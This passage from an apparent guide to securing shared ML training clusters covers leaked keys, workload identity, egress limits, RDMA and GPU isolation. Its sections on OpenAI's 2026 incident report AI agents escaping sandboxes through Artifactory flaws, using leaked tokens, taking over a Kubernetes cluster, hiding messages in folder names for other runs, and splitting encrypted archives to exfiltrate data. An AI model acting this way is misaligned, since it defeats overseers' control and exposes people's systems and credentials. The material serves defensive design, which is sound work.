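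The company sells tools for finding leaked keys. Its sample leaves out keys that had stopped working before its scanner first found them, so the 88 per cent probably overstates the share of leaked keys that keep working. Most of the accounts also seem to have been little used. The median spending for July was three cents among accounts where the researchers could see it. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's AWS account.

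Some owners had not acted on warnings. AWS had restricted 929 of the 7,590 working user keys after detecting that they were public, and at least 112 of those restrictions were about three years old or more. According to the technology news site Techzine, AWS responded that it alerts customers to exposed keys but that customers are responsible for replacing them. An expiry date stops a key from working even if its owner ignores the alert.

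Hugging Face was the largest single source, with 8,482 AWS keys in 3,394 public datasets. Truffle Security's separate scan of the site's public datasets found only 3,343 working AWS keys, perhaps because the larger figure covers keys found over four years. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the scan found 221,303 working credentials of all kinds in 6,003 datasets. The true number may be higher because about 18 per cent of the dataset repositories did not finish scanning cleanly.

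Most of the credentials had leaked elsewhere, and people had copied them into datasets along with web pages and public code. But a few came from the dataset's own publisher. The scan found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, 237 of them with write access, and traced 63 to owners who had uploaded them by accident. Researchers had left tokens in notebooks, cache files and backups. Publishing a job's working directory can expose tokens in the same way, so token files should be kept outside that directory, and the operator should check for credentials in anything that leaves the cluster.

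Deleting a leaked key from one dataset may leave copies in many others, so the owner has to disable the key at the service that issued it. Ayrey found that 44 per cent of the working credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and that one key appeared in 1,131.

### Removing credentials and narrowing roles

Most training programs read data and write checkpoints without calling the Kubernetes API. The operator can therefore turn off the automatic service-account token and enable it only for programs that need it, such as a launcher that starts other pods.

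Unit 42's *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments* gives some evidence of how often attackers target these tokens. It reports that Kubernetes-related attacks, including token theft, rose 282 per cent in a year, and that 22 per cent of cloud environments showed suspicious activity in 2025 that might indicate token theft. Both figures come from a company with a commercial interest, since Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks.

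In one of its cases, from mid-2025, attackers phished a developer at a cryptocurrency exchange and used the developer's open cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster. From the pod, they got the token of a management account that the exchange's deployment system used, which had broad permissions. They used the token to read secrets, put a backdoor in a production pod and move into the exchange's other cloud systems. They eventually stole millions in cryptocurrency. The developer's session should not have been able to start a pod under the management account, and the account should have had fewer permissions.

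A user who can create pods in a Kubernetes namespace can normally run them under any service account and mount any secret in that namespace. Management accounts should therefore have their own namespace, where researchers can't create pods. A training team's Kubernetes role can be limited to starting and stopping jobs and reading their logs in one namespace, and its cloud role can be limited to the team's own dataset and checkpoint buckets.

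In December 2025, Unit 42 saw intruders exploit a web software flaw to take cloud credentials from both environment variables and metadata services. An operator can block the metadata address with a network rule, as Hugging Face did after the intrusion into its systems. On AWS, an operator can also limit the metadata service's replies to one network hop, so they reach programs on the node but not pods with their own network. The hop limit doesn't stop pods that use host networking, because they share the node's network.

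Some cloud services deliver a pod's own credentials through the same metadata address that serves the node's. Google's managed Kubernetes, for example, can replace the normal metadata service with one that returns credentials for the pod. On these services, blocking the address completely would stop legitimate jobs. The operator should request credentials from an ordinary pod and check whether they belong to the pod or the node. The node's role should also have few permissions, since an attacker who gains root on the node can still use it.

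### An identity for each job

A job that needs cloud storage can use a workload identity, a short-lived credential that the cluster issues to one job because of what that job is. No one has to store a secret in the job beforehand. Many cloud services support this through OpenID Connect, a standard for one system to accept identities that another has verified. It works in four steps:

1. The Kubernetes control plane signs a token for the pod. The token names the pod's namespace and service account, the service that should accept it and the time it expires.
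2. The training program sends this token to the cloud provider's identity service.
3. The identity service checks the signature with the cluster's public key. It also checks that the token is meant for this service and that the named account may use the requested role.
4. The program receives temporary credentials for that role and uses them to read the dataset. It repeats the process before they expire.

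The third step depends on a rule that the operator writes. The rule should name one namespace and one service account, because a rule that accepts any token from the cluster lets every tenant use the role. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a breach in which attackers abused OpenID Connect to move from a software build system into a cloud account.

SPIFFE is a standard for workload identities that doesn't depend on a cloud provider, so it also suits an organisation's own machines. Its best-known implementation, SPIRE, has a central server and an agent on each node. The agent first proves to the server which node it is running on. When a program requests an identity, the agent gets facts about it, such as its user ID or pod, from the kernel or Kubernetes. If these match a rule the administrator has set, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token.

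An attacker with root on a node can defeat these checks by posing as any job on that node, but shouldn't be able to get identities for jobs that run only elsewhere. This is a large improvement over MUNGE, where one node's key is enough to impersonate every user in the cluster. The private key that signs workload identities is still as dangerous as any other signing key, so it belongs in the management zone or a separate signing service.

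### Keeping the secret in a proxy

Some outside services accept only an ordinary API key. The operator can keep the key in a proxy, a separate program that makes calls for the job. The job sends the proxy a request without the key. The proxy checks which job sent the request and whether that job may make this kind of call, then adds the key and forwards the request to the service.

An attacker inside the job can still make calls through the proxy, but can't copy the key and use it later from somewhere else. The proxy can limit each job's spending and record its requests. It should accept only a fixed list of destinations, or it could become a way around the cluster's network controls, like the web app that forwarded requests at Hugging Face. It also has to remove the key from any error message it returns.

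The proxy becomes a more attractive target because it holds many keys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy AI services that the company set up, including LiteLLM, which can run as a gateway to many AI models. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, attackers tried to get the gateway's master key from the running program. Removing keys from the disk doesn't prevent this, since the gateway needs them in memory.

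LiteLLM had a second malicious release in 2026. Wiz reports that version 1.107.0, released on 21 October, contained a program that stole cloud and AI credentials. If an operator had installed it on a central gateway, the attackers could have collected every tenant's keys at once. Running a separate proxy for each tenant limits the loss from a compromised proxy to that tenant's keys. Workload identity is usually better for services that support it, because it needs no permanent key.

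### Credentials for long training runs

A program that reads a credential only at startup will fail when the credential expires. A running program's environment variables are hard to change from outside, so a long job should get its credentials from a local agent or from a file that the cluster keeps up to date. The program also has to load each new credential, which current cloud libraries generally do but a researcher's own upload script may not.

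Renewal puts some load on the identity service. If a job renewed a one-hour credential every 48 minutes, each process would renew about 657 times over a 21.9-day run. With 6,144 GPUs and one process per GPU, each renewing separately, the service would receive an average of 128 requests a minute. If all the processes started together, their requests would arrive almost together. To reduce the load, one agent per node can fetch credentials for all of a job's processes there, and a small random delay can spread out the requests.

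In this example, the job can also continue through an outage of up to 12 minutes, because that is how long the old credential has left at renewal. In a longer outage, the program should keep its checkpoint on local disk and retry the upload later. A longer lifetime would allow for longer outages but give a thief more time to use a stolen credential. Four hours may be reasonable for a role that can only add checkpoints to one bucket, though not for one that can change the cluster's settings.

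The training program may not need a cloud credential. It can write checkpoints to a directory, from which a separate uploader copies them to the object store. The uploader runs no third-party model code, so hostile code in a model or package has to get past another boundary to reach the credential. The uploader should run in its own pod, because some cloud identity systems treat all the containers in a pod as the same program. It must reject links and unexpected file names, like the collector that takes converted files from an untrusted worker.

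### Tools that accept only fixed keys

For older tools that can't renew a credential or use a proxy, a service can create a new key when the job starts and delete it when the job ends. The tool uses it like an ordinary fixed key, but a thief can use it only during that job. This service needs permission to create keys, which makes it almost as sensitive as a signing key. It also has to delete keys after a crash, so it should regularly check for keys whose jobs no longer exist.

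If a service allows only one permanent key per account, the operator can create a separate account for the tool that needs the key. That account should have access to a single project and, where the service supports it, only from the cluster's network addresses. The job should receive the key in a file mounted only in the container that needs it. If the service allows two keys at once, the operator can replace one on a schedule without stopping jobs that use the other. According to Infobae, a common mistake when replacing keys is to delete the old one only from the platform that stores it, which leaves it valid at the service that issued it.

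Restrictions on a key help only if they prevent what a thief wants to do with it. One of the two keys that Wiz traced in October had restrictions, yet thieves still made more than a million successful calls with it. Limiting the key to certain models would have done little if access to those models was valuable enough to resell. Accepting calls only from the victim's network, or setting a low daily spending limit, would have prevented most of the loss.

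## Restricting network traffic

Hostile code that steals a credential from a training job still needs a network connection to use it or send it elsewhere. A default-deny policy blocks every connection except those the operator has listed, so the operator has to know which connections the job needs.

Kubernetes allows all traffic between pods by default, so an administrator has to add a network policy that blocks all traffic for a team's namespace, then add others that permit particular connections. Kubernetes accepts these policies even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce them, so the administrator should test that a blocked connection fails.

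### A rule table for one job

Suppose team A trains a PyTorch model on 16 nodes of its own in a Kubernetes cluster. The policy could permit the following traffic.

| Purpose | Who opens the connection | Destination | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the training processes | The job's pods | The same job's pods, in team A's namespace | All |
| Exchanging intermediate results | The nodes' network cards | Other nodes running the job | RDMA, on a separate network |
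| Reading data and saving checkpoints | The node | Team A's export on the file server | TCP 2049 |
| Installing packages | The job's pods | The internal mirror | TCP 443 |
| Getting credentials and recording results | The job's pods | The identity service and experiment tracker | TCP 443 |
| Looking up machine names | The job's pods | A name server that answers only for internal names | 53 |
| Starting and stopping pods | The node's kubelet and the API server | Each other | TCP 6443 and 10250 |
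| Collecting GPU readings | The monitoring server | The monitoring program on each node | TCP 9400 |
| Anything else | Anyone | Anywhere | Blocked and logged |

The node, rather than the job, connects to the file server and the control plane, so the pods don't need a route to either. If a pod could contact an AUTH_SYS file server directly, a program in the pod might send its own requests with another user's ID. The policy also doesn't allow traffic to the metadata service, which ordinary pods shouldn't reach.

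The first row permits every port because training frameworks are hard to confine to a few. Oracle's setup guide gives 29400 as PyTorch's default port, but PyTorch's processes also open connections on ports chosen at runtime. For Horovod, another training framework, the guide says to allow all TCP ports within the subnet, which lets tenants who share that subnet connect to each other's jobs. It's therefore better to restrict who can connect than which ports they use. The first row's rule should name team A's namespace as well as the job's label, because anyone who can create a pod can copy a label.

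On a Slurm cluster, administrators can enforce similar rules with a firewall on each node. If tenants share a node, administrators also need per-user firewalls, because the node's IP address no longer identifies a single tenant.

### Frameworks that trust the network

The rule for traffic between the job's own pods matters because PyTorch doesn't check who is connecting. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, warns that its distributed features are for internal communication only. For speed, they don't require authorisation or encrypt messages. They run work sent from anywhere, so anyone who can reach the job over the network can run code with the privileges of the user running the job.

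PyTorch's distributed features, like Ray, are designed for an isolated network, but a co-tenant is already inside that network. The documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models and uses the same PyTorch features, advises operators to block all incoming connections except those to its public interface. Only trusted machines should be able to reach its internal ports. An operator who can't add authentication to the framework has to restrict access at the network level instead.

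### Traffic the firewall never sees

Jobs exchange most of their data through RDMA, which lets one node read and write another's memory. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that at hundreds of gigabits per second, sending every message through the operating system can slow training. The network card therefore moves the data itself, sometimes straight into a GPU's memory.

Before a transfer, a program registers a region of memory with its network card and receives a memory key, which it gives to the program at the other end. That program puts the key and a memory address in each request. Before reading or writing the memory, the receiving card checks that the connection exists, that the request has the expected sequence number and that the key covers the address. The kernel helps set up the connection but doesn't handle the transfers, so its firewall can't filter them.

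The card's own checks can be weak. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) showed that an ordinary user could insert messages into another user's connection on the same card, even one the kernel had opened. The attack read and altered data on remote disks without permission. The cards tested didn't check whether a new connection duplicated an existing one, and the messages didn't identify which local connection had sent them.

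Encrypting the link between the two machines with IPsec didn't stop the attack, because the attacker and the victim both sent their messages through the encrypted link. The attack requires them to share a physical card with no virtualisation between them. A cluster that gives each tenant whole nodes avoids this sharing.

### Partition keys on InfiniBand

InfiniBand network cards and switches can keep tenants separate. An administrator assigns nodes to partitions through the subnet manager, the central program that configures the cards and switches. According to NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand equipment, each ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition and one marks the sender as a full or limited member. The receiving card, or the switch next to it, drops the packet unless that device's table lists the same partition and at least one end is a full member.

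Limited membership suits shared services. If a file server is a full member of a storage partition and the training nodes are limited members, every node can exchange data with the server but not with the other nodes. Programs can't move themselves to another partition, because only the subnet manager can change the table. But partitions leave several gaps:

- They don't hide data. As NVIDIA says, the keys only control access, so someone who controls a switch or taps a cable can read the traffic.
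- The packets that configure the network are exempt. An attacker with root on a node could try to pose as the subnet manager. The operator should set the management keys that guard against this, and turn on the card's filter for such packets. A tenant with root on a whole machine could turn the filter off unless the operator also locks the card's settings.
- The subnet manager identifies each card by a number that the card reports, which a compromised card could falsify. The manager isolates cards with duplicate numbers, but this can also cut off the genuine card. A fixed list of which card belongs on which switch port prevents the substitution.
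- A compromised job can still attack every node in its own partition.

NVIDIA's example also makes ordinary nodes limited members of the default partition, which exists so that managers can reach every node. If the ordinary nodes were all full members, they could reach one another through it even if their other partitions kept them apart. An auditor should check this first, since the tenant partitions may look correct even when the default partition is misconfigured. NVIDIA says its management software can now set up partitions and management keys together in minutes, compared with hours or days by hand.

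Partitions also don't divide the network card's capacity among tenants. *MTRDMA* (2026) reports that one tenant could reduce another's RDMA performance by 94.5 per cent by filling the card's internal memory. Splitting the card into one virtual card per tenant doesn't prevent this. Limiting how many connections and memory regions each tenant could create reduced the loss to 0.08 per cent. The limits work by intercepting requests in the tenant's own programs, so they suit clusters where the operator controls the software environment.

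### Separate Ethernet networks and smarter cards

RDMA can also run over Ethernet, as RoCE. Operators often give this traffic its own network. Oracle's GPU clusters have three networks, one of which carries only RDMA. A dedicated network keeps RDMA traffic away from login nodes and the internet, but it doesn't separate tenants whose nodes all connect to it. The switches have to separate them, using a virtual network or a list of permitted addresses for each tenant. The switches also have to tie each address to a physical port, because a tenant with root on a machine can forge its address. Oracle advises operators to assume that tenants who rent whole machines will probe the network cards.

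Some network cards have their own processors and operating system and can enforce rules on RDMA traffic. If only the operator can log in to the card, an attacker with root on the node can't change those rules. But the card is another computer to patch, and an attacker who breaks into it can bypass the rules for that node.

The card also has to keep up with the network. *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (Liu, Maltzahn and Ulmer, 2021) found that one card's processors might reach no more than half the expected speed on a 100 Gb/s network when they handled packets in software. Cards have improved since, but an operator should still check that the rules run in the card's dedicated circuits.

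### What encryption costs

Encrypting traffic closes the first gap in the list, but how much it slows the network depends heavily on which hardware does the encryption. In *RoCE BALBOA*, Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) encrypted RDMA traffic on a 100 Gb/s link, which can carry 12,500 MB per second. A server using all 16 of its processor cores reached about 3,600 MB per second, or 29 per cent of the link's capacity. An experimental network card reached full speed and added only 25 nanoseconds of delay. However, the card used a simple form of encryption that reveals repeated blocks of data and doesn't detect tampering, so a secure version would require more processing from the hardware. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) cites a test in which a commercial card processed IPsec traffic ten times as fast as software did.

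GPUs also exchange data within one machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, measured an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs with encrypted links. They didn't measure traffic between machines. In an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that confidential computing made each training step take 8.68 times as long on average with four GPUs, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2 they tested.

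Lee and colleagues explain that GPUs pass their results around a ring in small pieces, and each must decrypt and check every piece it receives. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown for that GPT-2 model to about threefold. The two studies used different models and training software, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from newer hardware.

An operator who controls the switches and gives tenants whole nodes can reasonably rely on network partitions to isolate most training traffic. Encryption is worth adding when tenants don't trust the operator or when the cables leave a guarded building.

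### Monitoring and management services left open

A node usually runs services that don't belong to any one job, and a default-deny policy has to cover them too. Lava's 2026 scan found copies of one such service, NVIDIA's GPU monitoring program DCGM Exporter, open to the internet. A firewall rule like the one in the table, which admits only the monitoring server, would have hidden every copy from the scan.

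The program also had a flaw that let outsiders disrupt it. According to Help Net Security, about a quarter of the exposed servers offered a debugging feature that kept requests open as long as the caller chose. Enough requests at once could exhaust the program's memory and crash it, leaving the operator without GPU readings, and could slow training on the same machine. The researchers found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's official container with its default settings, having first blamed careless operators. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10. Version 4.8.2 fixes it, and current versions leave the debugging feature off by default.

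On servers with RDMA network cards, Lava also found 12,096 exposed copies of Node Exporter, which reports on the rest of the machine. Some revealed the versions of the operating system, kernel and firmware, so an attacker could look up known flaws without testing the machine. At one GPU cloud provider, Voltage Park, customers had installed most of the exposed copies themselves. A provider can reduce this exposure by blocking internet access to these ports unless a customer requests it.

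Management controllers are more dangerous to expose. These small computers inside a server let an administrator restart or reinstall it even when its operating system has failed. Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* reports that Lava found 36,872 systems that responded over the internet to IPMI, a common management protocol. Because of a weakness in the protocol's login method, 24,650 of them gave out enough information for an attacker to guess passwords offline, without any limit on attempts. Controllers therefore belong on the administrators' management network, and no job should have a route to it.

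### Three ways to limit egress

Most training jobs need something from outside the cluster, even if only a package. The operator can let jobs get it in three ways.

| Option | What a job can download | How hostile code could still get data out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Only what is already on the cluster | Through a service or person that copies the job's output elsewhere | Someone has to fetch everything beforehand |
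| A proxy with a list of permitted sites | Anything on those sites | By uploading to a permitted site, or using one that forwards requests | The list tends to grow |
| An internal mirror | Approved packages, models and datasets | Through a flaw in the mirror, if the mirror can reach the internet | Someone has to keep it up to date |

A list of trusted sites gives less protection than it appears to, because many sites that offer downloads also accept uploads. OpenAI had a service that gave some research workloads controlled access to web content. On 26 May 2026, agents used it to write to Hugging Face with tokens that other people had leaked. They then set up a program there that forwarded their requests to other sites. The service should have refused uploads.

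A proxy must decrypt traffic to tell downloads from uploads, so the operator has to install the proxy's certificate in every job. Even then, a job can send out a little data in the URL of a download request, or in a DNS lookup if the name server forwards queries to outside servers. The name server in the rule table therefore answers only for internal names.

### OpenAI's package service as a route out

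The workloads in OpenAI's July 2026 incident had no direct internet access. They could install packages through Artifactory, an internal service that needed internet access to fetch them. On 26 May, agents first exploited a flaw that made Artifactory send requests on their behalf.

By early July, agents had also gained administrative control of the service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC the next day. The new version blocked the known weak points, and research workloads no longer received a shared password for it. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again through another flaw they had found in the same service.

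After the repairs, the service still sat between the jobs and the internet. An operator can avoid this mistake by assuming that a job can reach anything the services it contacts can reach. On the map of the cluster, the operator draws an edge from the job to each service it can contact, and from each service to every destination its own network rules allow. The assumption is pessimistic, since a service with no flaws wouldn't give the job its own access. But the operator can't know which services have no flaws, and OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in one product.

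In the rule table, team A's job can contact the internal mirror. If the mirror can contact the whole internet, the job could too, by exploiting a flaw in the mirror. To prevent this, the operator can split the mirror into an importer and a store. The importer fetches approved files from outside and copies them to the store, and jobs read only from the store. The store can't open connections to anything, and jobs can't contact the importer. An attacker who takes over the store could still try to attack the importer when it next connects, but would need a second flaw, in the importer itself, which is a program that does very little.

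Shared services can also connect jobs to one another. OpenAI's agents used Artifactory to leave notes, tools and stolen credentials for agents in other runs. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, the agents put messages in folder names. Read-only access prevents jobs from leaving such messages, and giving each job its own identity lets an administrator see which one made an unusual request.

### Two layers outside the job

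OpenAI first responded to the incident on 20 July by blocking all outbound network access from these research workloads. It later removed Artifactory from their environment. High-risk workloads may now get web content only from a cache. Other research workloads may fetch live web content if OpenAI approves the specific case.

OpenAI pairs its micro-VM rule with two network layers, one around each sandbox and one in the cluster's wider infrastructure. An attacker who escapes the sandbox should still face a second set of rules that the first machine doesn't control. This is OpenAI's own description of work that was still under way in August.

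The layers are independent only if no single credential can change both. On 19 July, agents who had taken over one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters found cloud credentials and used them to create load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to machines inside. The load balancers could have exposed some internal services, even though nobody had changed the nodes' firewall rules. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers there. Cluster administrators shouldn't hold the credentials for the outer firewall, because an attacker who takes over the cluster may get them.

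### Fetching files before the job starts

Researchers have good reason to dislike these restrictions. They often discover halfway through an experiment that they need another package or a different version of a model. If approval takes three days, some will look for a way around it, as the Kubeflow users did when they opened their dashboards to the internet.

On 8 May, an OpenAI agent also received a task without the files it needed. The spreadsheet task linked to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open without internet access, so it tried to break into Artifactory to get them. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, and supplying the files would have removed that reason for the attempt.

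Staged downloads meet much of the need for internet access. A researcher lists the models, datasets and packages a job needs, and the intake service fetches, checks and converts them. Once the files are in the internal store, the training job starts and runs without internet access. Files the organisation has already approved are available immediately, so delays mainly affect new ones. The operator can shorten these delays by approving common packages automatically after the usual waiting period and keeping someone available for urgent requests.

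Exploratory work needs more flexibility. A researcher could use a separate notebook with access to permitted sites but no private data, GPUs or lasting credentials, then list what the experiment used before moving it to the training cluster. If a job needs live access, the operator can grant it to named sites for a fixed time, because an exception with no end date is easy to forget.

### Limiting how much can leave

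Model weights are large, so a limit on outgoing traffic can protect them even after an attacker has found a way to send data out of the cluster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB. An attacker might compress the weights to a quarter of that size, with some loss of quality. The table shows the transfer time for each size, calculated by dividing the size by the available speed.

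| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2,000 GB | Time to copy 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

The limit has to apply to the whole cluster. If each of 64 nodes could send 10 Mb/s, an attacker who controlled all of them could copy the full model in about seven hours. A daily allowance can be stricter than a speed limit, because even 10 Mb/s adds up to 108 GB a day. If the cluster normally sends out 2 GB of logs a day, the operator could set the allowance at 5 GB. Copying the compressed model would then take 100 days of using the full allowance, which monitoring should detect.

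A gateway outside the nodes should enforce the allowance and count total traffic over several days. Measuring each file separately isn't enough, because attackers can split up the data. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. At 10 Mb/s, sending the whole archive would take about 13 seconds, so a volume limit does little to protect small files, and even less to protect passwords and tokens, which take up a few hundred bytes.

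Some clusters have to send large files out. Supercomputing centres run data transfer nodes to do this, and a company may need to deliver finished weights to the machines that serve its customers. The operator can send these files through a separate export service with its own data allowance for each project, and require a second person to approve any transfer of weights. Training jobs can then keep a very low limit on outbound data. The export service must send files only to a fixed list of destinations, because a job that could choose its own destination could use the service to get around that limit.

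## Separating tenants on nodes and GPUs

Network rules limit what a job can contact, but jobs from two tenants on the same node still share a kernel, local disks and sometimes a GPU. The table lists six ways to separate tenants, roughly in order of increasing strength and cost.

| Level | What tenants still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared node | The kernel, local disks, scheduler, storage and network, and sometimes a GPU | Little beyond good configuration |
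| Whole node per user | Login nodes, scheduler, storage and network | Idle processors and GPUs |
| Kubernetes namespace | The API server and, by default, the nodes' kernels | Writing and checking permissions |
| Virtual cluster | The underlying control plane and, by default, the nodes' kernels | Another control plane for each tenant |
| Dedicated machines | The underlying control plane, storage and network | Machines that stand idle between a tenant's jobs |
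| Dedicated cluster | The building, the administrators and often the cloud account | A second copy of nearly everything |

The order is approximate because these levels separate different things. A virtual cluster gives each tenant a separate API server with its own record of pods and permissions, and a program copies the pods to the underlying cluster, which runs them. Each tenant can administer their own virtual cluster without being able to change anyone else's. But a single kernel flaw can still expose two tenants if their pods run on the same node. Whole-node scheduling would prevent this. Operators can combine levels, for example by giving each virtual cluster its own machines.

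### Sharing a Slurm node

Slurm can run several users' jobs on one node, but administrators have to turn on most of the separation between them. The most important mechanism is the control group, which Slurm can use to limit each job to the processor cores, memory and GPUs it requested. Without the GPU limit, a job that asked for one GPU may be able to open every GPU on the node. Slurm can also use the control group to find and kill every process a job started, so that none is still running when the next user's job begins.

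The login module that keeps users off nodes where they have no running job has two versions. The newer one also places the login session in the job's control group, so the session ends when the job ends.

Many programs write temporary files to a directory that every user on the node can list. Slurm can instead give each job a private temporary directory and delete it afterwards. Administrators can add a clean-up script that runs as root after each job and removes anything left in shared memory or on the GPU. If the script fails, Slurm stops sending jobs to the node until an administrator has looked at it.

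Linux also lets every user list other users' processes, including the full command that started each one. These commands can contain file names, project names and sometimes passwords. Mounting /proc, the directory that holds this information, with the option `hidepid=2` hides other users' processes.

### MIT Lincoln Laboratory's design

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre combines several of these settings with its own tools. In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) argue that almost every HPC user writes code but few are professional developers. The centre can't make all that code secure, so it tries to make each user's account a safe place to run insecure code.

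The centre hides other users' processes and jobs, and it allocates whole nodes to one user at a time. Hiding processes is still useful on the login nodes, where many people work at once. It also protected the centre from CVE-2020-27746, a Slurm flaw, before it was announced.

Users can't open their home directories to others, even by accident. Root owns each home directory, and a kernel change stops ordinary users from granting permissions to everyone. Users share files through project groups instead, and a named data steward approves each member. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find this bureaucratic.

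The centre also built a firewall that decides by user instead of by address. An earlier paper, Prout, Arcand and colleagues' *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016), explains how it works. When a program opens a new connection, the receiving node holds the first packet and asks a small service on each of the two nodes which user owns the program at its end. The firewall accepts the connection in four cases:

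- The same user owns both programs.
- The connecting user belongs to the listening program's main group. A user can change that group to let a project team in.
- The listening program uses a port below 1024, which normally only root can open.
- An administrator has exempted one of the two users, as for system services.

This suits PyTorch's distributed training, which accepts work from anyone who can connect. Another user's job couldn't connect, even from the same node, and the researcher wouldn't have to configure anything.

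The firewall checks only the first packet of each connection, so it had no noticeable effect on large transfers over a 10 Gb/s network. Opening thousands of short connections took about 90 per cent longer, and the delay grew when eight or more threads opened them at once. This delay would have little effect on a training job that opens its connections at the start and keeps them open.

The firewall controls RDMA traffic only if the program first sets up the transfer over an ordinary connection, as most programs do. It also relies on each node to identify its users correctly, so an attacker with root on a node could presumably make that node's service return a false identity, much as they could send a false user ID to an AUTH_SYS file server.

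Prout and colleagues list remaining leaks, including the names of files in shared temporary directories and one kind of local connection between programs. They report no results from testing the separation against attacks, so the paper is better evidence that a large centre can work this way than of how well the separation would hold.

### Three ways to share a GPU

A GPU is expensive enough that operators often want several jobs to use one. NVIDIA offers three main ways to do this.

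Time-slicing makes jobs take turns on the whole GPU, while Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets them run on it at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which only some GPU models support, divides the hardware into as many as seven smaller GPUs.

| Method | Memory | Caches | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces, but one job can use up the memory | Shared | Some faults stop every job on the GPU |
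| MPS | Separate address spaces on current GPUs, with optional limits | Shared, with jobs using them at the same moment | A serious fault in one job can stop the others |
| MIG | A fixed part of the memory for each instance | A separate share of the main cache for each instance | A fault normally stays within one instance |

A separate address space stops a program from directly reading a neighbour's memory, but it doesn't control where the data is physically stored. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) points out that time-slicing can put two tenants' data in the same memory bank, a block of rows within a chip. MIG divides the memory by channel, so two tenants never share a bank, which greatly reduces their exposure to the bit-flip attacks described below.

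Time-slicing and MPS suit jobs from one user or from a team whose members trust one another. MIG is the best of the three for separate tenants, though their jobs still depend on the same driver and physical card. Unless the tenants run in separate virtual machines, they also share the node's kernel.

### Leftover data and side channels

According to Prout and colleagues, the previous job's data stays in a GPU's memory and registers when the scheduler gives the GPU to another user, so Lincoln Laboratory runs the vendor's clearing procedure in Slurm's clean-up script. The lab also changes the permissions on each GPU's device file so that only the user allocated that GPU can open the file.

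*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reviews prior work, including studies that recovered images and machine-learning outputs from leftover GPU memory. Preventing this adds little overhead, since the operator only has to clear the memory once per job. On a time-sliced GPU, however, a clean-up script that runs only after the whole job ends won't protect memory that a program releases while the other tenant is still running.

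A side channel reveals information through a job's effect on shared hardware. For example, a program can time its own memory accesses. Slower accesses may mean that another job is using the same cache, and the pattern of delays can reveal something about that job's work. Lin and colleagues report that researchers have used GPU side channels to recover pixels and model parameters. They cite a study by Dutta and others of machines with several GPUs, so giving each tenant a separate GPU in the same machine may not remove every channel. Giving each tenant whole nodes removes the channels that depend on sharing a machine.

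### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. Rowhammer attacks read some rows so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge and their bits change. The attacker never writes to the altered row, so ordinary memory permissions don't prevent this. Modern chips are designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, but attackers can evade this protection by also reading decoy rows.

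In 2025, Lin and colleagues were the first to show that this works on a separate graphics card. They produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. In tests on five image classifiers, a single flip reduced accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to below 0.5 per cent. The damage depends on which bit changes, and two of the four flips they tried had almost no effect.

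Later attacks targeted page tables, which record the memory each program may use. *GPUBreach* (2026) altered these tables to gain access to all of the GPU's memory and then to the whole system. The paper lists GPUs shared between Kubernetes containers among the settings at risk.

These attacks produced few flips, and NVIDIA advised owners to turn on error correction, which repairs any single wrong bit in a small block of memory. GPUThor, the attack that defeated this protection, reads the rows next to its target much more often than the decoys. On the A6000 with error correction off, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, 45 for GPUBreach and 758 for another attack, GDDRHammer. The A5000, one of three related cards also tested, was the most vulnerable, with about 378,000 flips per gigabyte.

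With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. Error correction detects two wrong bits but can't repair them. It may miss three wrong bits, or change a correct one. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one unrepairable error per hour. Each of these errors makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it or restarts the machine, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. An attacker could therefore interrupt another tenant's work without being able to read it.

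With error correction on, Lin and colleagues took about four days to find suitable memory locations on their A6000, and then less than two minutes to gain root on the machine. Some machines use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. Turning it on stopped their attack through detected errors from gaining root, but not their attack through an undetected triple error. They found only one such triple error, so repeating that attack on another card may take more luck.

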